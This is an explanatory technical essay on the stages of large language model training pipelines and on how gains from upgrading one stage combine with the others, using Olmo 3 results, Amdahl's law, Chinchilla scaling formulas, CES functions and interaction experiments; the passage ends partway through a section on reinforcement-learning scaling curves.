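# Bottlenecks and diminishing returns from upgrading single stages of AI training pipelines

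## The stages of a training pipeline and how each is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, giving a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train the model in stages, which together make up the training pipeline. They first train it to predict an enormous amount of ordinary text, then a smaller and more selected body of text, and then to imitate good answers to questions. In the last stage, the model writes its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Each stage has its own data, objective and measure of success.

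A laboratory can upgrade one stage without changing the others, for example by collecting more text for the first stage or building a better scorer for the last. How much the finished model gains depends partly on the other stages. One of them may be a bottleneck, meaning that its current quality limits what upgrades elsewhere can add. Diminishing returns, where each further equal investment in a stage adds less than the one before, may come from a bottleneck elsewhere or from the stage itself. Distinguishing these causes requires experiments that change one stage at a time.

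Many developers release only their finished models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are public at every stage. The larger of the two model sizes has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Its first complete version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, with roughly 47 days spent on pretraining and mid-training and nine on everything after.

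### Pretraining and mid-training

Pretraining starts from random parameters. The larger Olmo 3 read 5.5 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic documents and computer code. At each position the model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as a sum of log-probabilities, which training maximises. Reverse the sign, average over the T tokens of a text, and the result is the pretraining loss:

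$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x_t for the token at position t, and x_{<t} for all the tokens before it. Developers measure the loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on, and a lower loss is better. The loss is the logarithm of another common measure, perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

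Small trial models tend to answer maths and coding questions no better than chance, so their benchmark scores are little help in choosing training data. For these early decisions, Ettinger and colleagues used bits per byte, a measure closely related to the loss. It is based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, and a lower value is better.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently. Post-training then adapts the model further, which is generally necessary before anyone can put it to practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

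Mid-training comes between pretraining and post-training, and continues next-token training on selected data. The term has no agreed definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, based on hearsay, to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that uses more specialised data and is shorter than pretraining but longer than fine-tuning.

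Olmo 3's mid-training mix was 100 billion tokens of synthetic maths problems, code, question-and-answer pairs, worked reasoning and filtered web pages. For the larger model, the team ran mid-training twice and averaged the resulting parameters. The model's score on the team's composite of maths benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 69.7, and its code score rose from 29.8 to 39.7. The team then trained the model on long documents so that it could handle about 65,000 tokens at once. After this step the code score was still 39.7, but the maths score had fallen to 61.4, losing more than a third of its mid-training gain before post-training began.

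### Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers. The objective is again the log-probability of the next token, but only the tokens of the answer count. Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.25 million examples. Other language models wrote most of the answers, which included long passages of reasoning before the conclusion. Developers can measure the loss on held-out example answers, but they more often judge the stage by benchmarks. After SFT, the larger Olmo 3 model solved 66.2% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students.

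Olmo 3 then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each of the 200,000 prompts came with a better and a worse answer, and training raised the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The model's AIME score rose to 70.7%. Many pipelines skip DPO. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often go straight to reinforcement learning when a program can check the answers.

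### Reward models and verifiers

Reinforcement learning needs a rater, which is whatever scores the answers: a person, a model or a program. People cannot read the millions of answers that a long run produces, so in the standard recipe their judgements go into a reward model, a neural network that stands in for them. They compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better. The reward model r gives every answer a single number, and training fits those numbers to the choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry:

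$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

For a prompt x with answers y₁ and y₂, the formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If y₁ scores one point higher than y₂, the formula predicts that people will prefer y₁ 73% of the time.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that one advantage of this design is that developers can evaluate the reward model in isolation. The common measure is preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Guessing yields 50%. Malik and colleagues made the test harder by giving most questions four answers, only one of them correct, so that guessing yields 25% on those questions. The best reward model on their list scored 84.1 out of 100.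 This kind of accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are.

A verifier checks whether an answer is correct. Olmo 3 used several. For maths, a program put the model's answer and the reference answer into a standard form and returned 1 if they matched and 0 if not. For code, the verifier ran tests. For open-ended conversation, there was nothing to check against, so another language model gave a mark between 0 and 1. The natural score for a verifier is its error rate, which counts both the correct answers it rejects and the wrong ones it accepts.

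### Reinforcement learning

The language model in this stage goes by the name of policy. Its objective, in the form that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and many others use, is the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

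- x is a prompt from the training set D, and y is an answer that the policy π_θ writes to it.
- r(x, y) is the rater's score for that answer.
- 𝔼 means the average, over prompts and over the answers that the policy would give.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT.
- D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. For each answer the policy might write, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, then average over the policy's answers. The result is zero if the two models agree.
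- β sets the price of moving. At zero, only the rater counts.

The penalty is used because a reward model is trained on answers from the starting model. Its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from that model, which can lead to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Ettinger and colleagues left out the penalty, as many recent projects do, and reported that this did not cause over-optimisation.

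Because a score from a test suite or a human has no gradient with respect to the parameters, policy-gradient methods learn from scored attempts. The policy writes an answer, the rater scores it, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the score expected for that prompt. The difference is the advantage. The algorithm then changes the parameters slightly to make every token of the answer more probable if the advantage is positive, or less probable if it is negative. The size of the change grows with the size of the advantage.

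Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method Olmo 3 built on, takes the baseline from other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy generates eight answers and two are correct. The mean score is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The all-wrong case is why *What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". Ettinger and colleagues discarded both kinds of group and drew new prompts to replace them.

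Olmo 3 had about 105,000 prompts for this stage. The first release stopped after 750 steps; the team later continued the run to 2,300 and called the result Olmo 3.1. The scores of the larger model along the way were:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of RL | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
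| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Preference tuning raised the chat score by nine and a half points, but that gain was gone by the end. A finished model's quality therefore always means its quality on a chosen set of tasks, and an upgrade can look good or worthless depending on which tasks are chosen.

Reinforcement learning also has its own measure, the average reward during training, but it predicts benchmark results poorly. When Ettinger and colleagues trained on a single kind of task, the policy received higher training rewards on that task than when they trained on a mix of tasks, but it had no matching advantage on the benchmarks.

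### One attempt, many attempts and best-of-N

For tasks with a checkable answer the basic measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Because the policy answers at random according to its probabilities, evaluators average over repeated attempts, 32 per problem for AIME in the case of Olmo 3. The companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, estimate it by generating n answers to a problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

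$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and then averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@k. For example, if one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, and another solves every problem half of the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts per problem, the first model stays at 50%, while the second reaches 94%. The second also gives reinforcement learning a much stronger training signal, because every problem yields a mix of right and wrong answers to compare.

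Best-of-N selection uses a rater without training anything. The policy writes N answers, the rater scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. With a verifier that never errs, the chosen answer is correct whenever any of the N is, so accuracy equals pass@N, while a rater that chooses at random gives pass@1. A useful rater gives an accuracy between the two. Because the policy's parameters stay fixed, testing a rater this way takes fairly little compute.

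### A stage's own score and the quality of the finished model

All of these measures describe the output of one stage. What a developer wants is the quality of the model that comes out at the end. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses the relation compactly, by writing the finished model as a nest of functions:

$$M_{\text{final}} = \text{post}\big(\text{mid}\big(\text{pre}(M_{\text{random}})\big)\big)$$

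A stage's own score measures that stage's output, while the final score measures the output of the whole pipeline. A better stage score does not guarantee a better final score.

Kang and colleagues report a case in which a higher score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did not lead to a better model after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, an openly available model, on worked maths solutions, varying the number of epochs (passes through the same solutions), and then ran reinforcement learning. Average pass@1 over seven maths benchmarks rose up to four epochs when measured straight after SFT, but only up to two when measured after reinforcement learning. The model trained for eight epochs scored higher after SFT than the one trained for two, but visibly lower after reinforcement learning. A team responsible only for SFT, with the SFT score as its target, would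 have chosen the eight-epoch model over the two-epoch one and used four times the SFT compute to train it.

The two kinds of score are usually related, but only loosely. In another set of runs by Kang and colleagues, on Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT accounted for 43% of the variation in the final score. Reward model scores seem to be a less reliable guide to later results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models meant to fit individual users' tastes, first by benchmark accuracy and then by the results of using them. On a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, its own benchmark reached 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, while two existing benchmarks fell between 0.03 and 0.14. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between scores on their more general benchmark and best-of-N results, but warn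 that the top-scoring reward model may still produce a poor policy.

### What "left unchanged" means

An experiment that upgrades one stage has to hold the others fixed. Usually the experimenter fixes the recipe, rerunning the other stages with the same data, objective and number of steps from a new starting point. The resulting parameters all differ, because a new base model produces a new fine-tuned model. With a reward model, the experimenter can instead freeze the network itself. However, Malik and colleagues found that results can degrade significantly when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models, so a new base model paired with the old reward model may do badly because of the mismatch alone.

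Settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, raise a similar problem. Ettinger and colleagues had to search for good values at each post-training stage for a given base model. An experimenter who keeps the old values may mistake poor tuning for a bottleneck. Searching again reduces that risk but, strictly speaking, also changes the later stage. Whether to hold the later stage fixed is rarely a question outside experiments because, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep revising their preference data and reward models as they go.

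Ettinger and colleagues made such a comparison with the smaller Olmo 3, which has 7 billion parameters. They ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the model after SFT alone, and again on the model after SFT and DPO. Before reinforcement learning, DPO raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 2.6 points (72.7 against 70.1). After reinforcement learning, the difference was 2.2 points (74.1 against 71.9). These are single runs, and the 0.4-point change may be noise. The two models also trained on somewhat different prompts, because the team had removed those that each starting model already solved more than 62.5% of the time. As a check, the team also trained the SFT model on the other model's prompts, and it did about as well as on its own.

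## How the gains of separate stages combine

In the smaller Olmo 3 model, the gains from preference tuning and reinforcement learning were nearly additive. With other pairs of upgrades, the gains multiply, overlap, or appear only once both upgrades are in place, so a developer choosing where to invest needs to know which pattern applies.

Four simple formulas cover most of the ways the gains from two stages can combine. They differ most clearly in what happens when one stage improves without limit and the other stays fixed.

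### Shares of time

Amdahl's law concerns jobs whose parts run one after another. If someone speeds up one part, the others still take as long as before, and they limit the total gain. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented the argument in 1967:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the improved part's share of the original running time, s is how many times faster that part now runs, and S is how many times faster the whole job runs.

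In the simplest reinforcement learning systems, each training step consists of writing answers, scoring them and updating the parameters, one after another. Suppose a step lasts 100 seconds and writing the answers takes 70 of them. Doubling the writing speed saves 35 seconds, which makes the step 1.54 times as fast. A second doubling saves only 17.5 seconds. Even if writing took no time, the other stages would still take 30 seconds, so faster writing alone can make the step at most 3.33 times as fast. Returns diminish even though further doublings may be no harder to achieve than the first.

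The figure of 70% is realistic. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each phase took when training models with 14 billion parameters on 32 GPUs. The last column below applies Amdahl's law to each phase's share of the time.

| Task | Writing answers | Scoring | Updating parameters | Greatest speed-up from faster writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 72% | 5% | 23% | 3.6 |
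| Code | 66% | 13% | 21% | 2.9 |
| Answers judged by another model | 71% | 7% | 22% | 3.4 |

The speedups measured in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) closely match Amdahl's law. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens at once and the model being trained verifies them together, which saves time without changing the probabilities of the answers. With a base model of 8 billion parameters, writing time fell from 100.0 to 56.6 seconds per step, a factor of 1.77, while the rest of the step still took about 51 seconds. The whole step became 1.41 times faster, and the law gives 1.40. With a model that could already reason at length, writing became 1.54 times faster and the whole step 1.35 times faster, and the law gives 1.34.

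Accuracy on a mathematics competition followed the same course with and without the draft model. The upgrade therefore produced the same policy sooner. To get a better policy, a developer would have to use the saved time, for example by training for more steps.

The share p varies widely between workloads. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), cites measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. Their own runs gave 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with long reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a maths model and 84% for a code model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. Infinitely fast writing would make a step almost twice as fast at a share of 49%, and 20 times as fast at 95%.

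Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers take on bigger jobs. Let q be the share of time that the improved part takes on the new, faster system. If the remaining parts take no longer than before, the new system does

$$S' = (1-q) + q\,s$$

times as much work in the same period. With q at 70% and writing ten times faster, the result is 7.3, whereas Amdahl's law with p at 70% gives 2.7. Reinforcement learning partly bears Gustafson out, because answers tend to lengthen as training proceeds, as *History Rhymes* also reports. But the extra tokens must also pass through the parameter update, so the other phases grow too. The real gain probably lies between the two figures.

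### The weakest link

Some parts run side by side, and the next step cannot begin until all of them have finished. The slowest part then sets the pace. With a and b as the speeds of two such parts,

$$\text{output} = \min(a, b)$$

If a is 60 and b is 80, raising b to 800 adds nothing. Raising a to 80 adds the full 20 points, but raising it further adds nothing because b is then the bottleneck. The gains therefore stop abruptly, whereas Amdahl's curve flattens gradually towards its limit.

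When a text is too long for one processor, several processors share it, and each computes on one piece while receiving the next over the network. In *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write the duration of such a step as the larger of the computing time and the transfer time. Computing time grows with the square of the text's length, while transfer time grows in proportion to the length, so computing is the bottleneck for long texts. Spreading the same text over more processors can eventually make the network the bottleneck instead.

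Overlapping the phases of reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Iso and colleagues used 12 machines to generate answers while four others trained on slightly older answers. The training machines were idle for only 10.4 seconds per step. Speculative decoding cut this to 0.6 seconds, and the step shrank from 75.0 to 60.5 seconds, a 1.24x speed-up. Generating answers even faster could save at most the remaining 0.6 seconds, about 1% of the step, unless the team moved some machines from generation to training.

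Quality can follow a similar pattern. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data and is trained on artificial tables. The paper reports upgrades to both the network's architecture and the program that generates the tables. The old architecture trained on the new tables only matched the old system. The new architecture trained on the old tables did worse than the old system, and its validation loss worsened in the second half of training. The model improved only when the two upgrades were combined. If the weakest stage simply limited quality, that could explain why either upgrade alone would add nothing, but not why the new architecture alone did harm.

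### Additive terms

The best-known formula of the additive kind comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla. It predicts the pretraining loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Model size and data are two inputs to the same stage, but the arithmetic would be the same for two stages.

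The original constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model like Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.937. An infinitely large model trained on the same data would eliminate only the size term. The predicted loss would fall to 1.853, and perplexity would fall by about 8%, from 6.9 to 6.4.

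Each doubling of the model's size reduces the size term by 21%, so getting half of that small gain requires a model 7.7 times as large, with about 540 billion parameters. Getting nine tenths of it requires a model nearly 900 times as large.

In the formula, the returns from enlarging the model diminish because of the size term alone, so what looks like a data bottleneck is not one. The size term does not contain D, the amount of data, so making the model infinitely large lowers the loss by 0.083 whether it is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens or a hundred times more. The amount of data still affects the loss that the infinite model ends up with.

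A later analysis changed the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of its lead authors confirmed, and the paper had rounded the data exponent too coarsely. For the same model and data, the two sets of constants give:

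| | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that no upgrade removes | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Gain from an infinite model, data fixed | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Gain from infinite data, model fixed | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |

With the new constants, the gain from an infinite model barely changes, but the gain from infinite data falls by more than half. The two gains are now about equal, whereas with the original constants the gain from infinite data was clearly larger.

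Even the refit only weakly supports calculations about infinity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. When they extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most and least optimistic fits differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the data set, in the compute required to reach a given loss.

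### Imperfect substitutes and products

A finished model answers many kinds of questions. The base model may limit its performance on some of them, and the rater on others. Averaged over all of them, the sharp corners of the weakest link blur into a curve. Economists describe such curves with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, which they devised for inputs like labour and machinery that can partly replace each other:

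$$y = \big(w\,a^{\rho} + (1-w)\,b^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on input a. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can make up for a lack of the other. At ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and y is their weighted average. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, y approaches the smaller of the two inputs.

With equal weights and ρ = −1, the formula reduces to 2ab/(a+b), so output is 1 when both inputs are 1. With b held at 1, doubling a raises output to 1.33, and multiplying a by ten raises it to 1.82. As a keeps growing, output approaches a limit of 2. The limit is 4 when ρ = −0.5 and 1.41 when ρ = −2.

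Amdahl's law is the same function with ρ = −1, applied to speeds, with p as the weight of the improved part. The overall speedup is limited to 2 when p is 50%, as just found, and to 3.33 when p is 70%.

As ρ approaches zero, the limit on output disappears and the function becomes a product of powers, which for equal weights is √(ab). Each quadrupling of a then doubles output, whatever b is, so returns diminish but output never plateaus. In a plain product, y = ab, returns do not diminish. A lower b reduces the absolute gain from improving a but leaves the percentage gain unchanged.

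Iso and colleagues describe learning speed as effectiveness multiplied by throughput. Effectiveness is how much the policy learns from a given amount of work, and throughput is how much work the system does per hour. If effectiveness stays the same, doubling throughput doubles learning speed, however low the effectiveness is. Iso and colleagues chose speculative decoding because many other ways of raising throughput change effectiveness.

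### Testing for an interaction

A single flattening curve cannot show which formula applies. If a developer doubles the compute for reinforcement learning and gains only one point, the base model may be limiting the policy, or the method may have little room left to improve it. Repeating the experiment with a better base model helps to separate the two explanations. If the doubling again adds one point, reinforcement learning is reaching its own diminishing returns, whereas a gain of five points means the old base model was a bottleneck.

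The smallest such experiment is a grid of four models: one with neither upgrade, one with each upgrade alone, and one with both. Write their scores as M₀₀, M₁₀, M₀₁ and M₁₁. The interaction, in the form that *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) and many other works use, is

$$\Delta = M_{11} - M_{10} - M_{01} + M_{00}$$

It is the gain from making both upgrades together minus the sum of their separate gains. A positive value means each upgrade adds more when the other is present, as expected with a bottleneck. A negative value suggests overlap, as when two upgrades fix the same weakness. The table applies the test to four rules, with both inputs and the output starting at 1.

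| Rule | One input doubled | Both doubled | One input without limit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Square root of the product | 1.41 | 2.00 | no limit | 0.17 |
| Average | 1.50 | 2.00 | no limit | 0.00 |

The Chinchilla formula also has zero interaction, even though its gains have a limit. A limit on what one upgrade can add is therefore not enough to show that there is a bottleneck elsewhere.

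For preference tuning and reinforcement learning in the smaller Olmo 3, the interaction is 74.1 − 72.7 − 71.9 + 70.1, or −0.4 points. This result is hard to interpret because it combines the errors of four scores. If those errors are independent and each is half a point, the interaction has an error of one point. Measuring an interaction therefore takes more repeated runs than measuring a single gain to the same precision.

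A four-cell experiment can also miss a bottleneck that appears only at higher levels. If output equals the smaller of a and b, and b is 5, raising a from 2 to 4 gives full returns and improving b makes no difference. Only a grid with more levels can show that output stops rising once a reaches 5. Researchers have tested combinations of reward models and policies in such grids, and have fitted a joint law to pretraining and reinforcement learning.

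Many reports of new models use a design that needs fewer training runs but cannot detect interactions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) starts from a baseline and switches to new data, then a new architecture, then new training settings, keeping each change as it goes. The new data improved all 13 reported metrics. But the paper tests the new architecture only with the new data, so the comparison cannot show whether the architecture would have helped as much with the old data.

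The measured gain from an upgrade also depends on whether the experimenter adds it to the old system or removes it from the new one. Suppose output equals the smaller of two inputs, and two upgrades each raise a different input from 1 to 2. Adding either upgrade alone to the old system leaves output at 1. Removing either one from the new system halves output, so each appears to be worth a factor of 2 and the pair a factor of 4, although together they only double output.

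Separate gains often don't multiply in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much compute several improvements to small language models saved. Multiplying the separate savings gave a 21.7-fold reduction in compute relative to an older type of network, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction. Overlap between the improvements would explain the shortfall if each was measured by adding it to the old system, and mutual dependence could explain it if each was measured by removing it from the new one.

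When the inputs vary continuously, the counterpart of Δ is the mixed derivative, the rate at which the benefit of one input changes as the other grows. For any additive formula it is exactly zero. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated it on a published grid of about 400 pretraining runs and found that it was not zero anywhere. Larger models gained more from extra data, and larger data sets gained more from extra parameters. The formula they propose raises the sum of the two Chinchilla terms to a power k:

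$$L = E + \Big(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\Big)^{k}$$

At k = 1, this is the additive formula. Their fits on that grid and on one of their own gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45, which imply a strong interaction between the terms. For example, if k is 0.4 and each term is 0.5, the reducible part of the loss is (0.5 + 0.5)^0.4 = 1. Removing either term lowers it only to 0.5^0.4 ≈ 0.76, while removing both lowers it to zero.

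The additive formula still explained 99.5% of the variance on the published grid. Its errors were large mainly at the edges, where a small model was trained on a lot of text or a large model on very little. On the researchers' own grid, for runs well beyond the fitted range, the average error was 5.2% for the additive formula and 0.7% for the new one. The original Chinchilla measurements are much closer to additive. Whether model size and data interact therefore seems to depend on the data and the architecture, and a high share of explained variance is not enough to tell whether they do.

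### Results that imitate a bottleneck

A benchmark can be too easy to show the gain from an upgrade. If a model already solves 97% of the questions, no upgrade to any stage can add more than three points, and some of the remaining questions may have wrong reference answers. Developers can check for this problem by testing the same models on a harder benchmark.

Any score with a floor and a ceiling can distort interactions, even far from saturation. Suppose two upgrades are independent and each multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4. On a benchmark where the old model solves 50% of the problems, either upgrade alone raises the score to 88%, and both together raise it to 98%. The interaction is −28 points, which looks like overlap. On a harder benchmark where the old model solves 2%, the same two upgrades raise the score to 12% separately and 50% together. The interaction is then +28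 points, which looks like a bottleneck.

The choice of scale matters even without such limits. The square root of a product has an interaction of 0.17 in the table above, but its interaction is zero on a logarithmic scale. If an upgrade adds nothing with the old version of the other stage but something with the new version, that pattern holds on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. *TabICLv2* shows this pattern, since the new tables helped only the new architecture, which is stronger evidence of dependence than a modest positive Δ.

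Later training can also fail to benefit from an upgrade because its settings still suit the old model. A similar problem occurs within pretraining, where developers usually lower the learning rate along a planned curve. The Chinchilla paper found that planning the curve for a run more than 25% longer than the actual one left the learning rate too high at the end and clearly worsened the loss. Someone who changed the length of training but kept the old curve would misjudge the value of the extra data. Tuning every cell of the grid with equal care avoids this but multiplies the compute required.

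Differences in random starting values can be mistaken for an interaction. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compared two architectures on two treatments of the data and at first found an interaction of −0.69. Both architectures used the same random seed, but the program created their parameters in a different order, so 53 of the 140 blocks of parameters they shared started with different values. After the experimenters copied the shared starting values from one architecture to the other, the estimate was +0.07, with a margin of error that included zero.

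### Model recipes crossed with data

In September 2026, Patel and Han published a grid that paired each of seven model recipes with each of seven collections of training text. There was one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe is a model's architecture plus the methods and settings used to train it. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier had filtered for quality.

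Patel and Han compared runs by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because the training texts differed and comparing pretraining losses would have been misleading. Every run had the same tokeniser, batch size and maximum text length. For each budget, Patel and Han chose the best balance of model size and data. They set the learning rate by a rule fitted to trial runs, except for OLMo 2, where they used its published recipe. This reduces the risk of mistaking poor tuning for a bottleneck.

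They expressed progress as a compute multiplier, which compares a reference system's compute budget with the smallest budget at which the newer system reaches the same score. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient since 2019, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient.

To test for independence, they fitted the benchmark scores of the 49 combinations at about a third of that budget with an additive model:

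$$\text{score} = \text{mean} + \text{recipe effect} + \text{data effect}$$

This explained 88% of the variance. The other 12% includes both interaction and noise, which the grid cannot separate because each combination had only one run. Patel and Han concluded that the gains were mostly independent, since better recipes and better text were each useful without a particular choice of the other.

How strongly the 88% supports this depends on how well an additive model would fit if there were a bottleneck. On a noiseless seven-by-seven grid where both inputs rise in equal steps from 1 to 7 and the output is the smaller of the two, an additive model still explains 79% of the variance. Noise would normally lower that figure, so the measured 88% is evidence against such a strict bottleneck, but it does not rule out a milder one. The CES function with ρ = −1 yields 90% on the same grid, even though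 improving one of two equal inputs without limit can at most double the output.

The compute multipliers of 12.0 and 3.7 would give a 44-fold improvement if they multiplied, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over the six years. As with the small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gains did not multiply, and either overlap or dependence could be the reason. Some recipe improvements may also help only at larger compute budgets. A modern system needs so little compute to match the 2019 score that such improvements would have little effect on this measurement.

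That possibility matters when applying the result to frontier models. Chinchilla used almost 60,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in the grid, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Patel and Han suggest that many recipe changes mattered mainly because they kept very large runs stable and affordable, a benefit that researchers cannot measure in small runs. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb text of mixed quality.

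The choice of benchmarks also limits how far the result generalizes. Models trained on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, code and patents, scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmark questions resemble ordinary English web pages. Tests of programming or mathematics might have ranked the datasets differently and shown a different interaction. Both axes of the grid belong to pretraining, so the result doesn't show whether a base model limits what reinforcement learning can add.

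## Changes that raise the limit of reinforcement learning and changes that only speed it up

Patel and Han's compute multiplier assumes that the old system would reach the new system's score with enough compute. That may not be true in reinforcement learning, because a policy's score can plateau despite further training. A better training recipe may reach the same plateau sooner, or it may plateau at a higher score that the old recipe would never reach.

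### A curve with a limit and a speed

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate these two effects by fitting a curve to the policy's score on held-out problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

- R(C) is the share of answers that are correct after an amount of compute C, here measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour).
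- R₀ is the score at the start.
- A is the asymptote, the score that the policy approaches as compute grows without bound.
- C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steeply the score climbs around that midpoint. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, but only nine times as much if B is 2.

A is the limit on the score, and C_mid and B determine how quickly training approaches it. Halving C_mid halves the compute needed to reach any given score without changing the limit. Speculative decoding has this effect because it produces the same policy in fewer GPU-hours.

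Suppose two recipes start from the same model, which solves 20% of the problems, and both have a B of 2. The fast recipe has an asymptote of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has an asymptote of 70% and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 44% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 48% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 60% |
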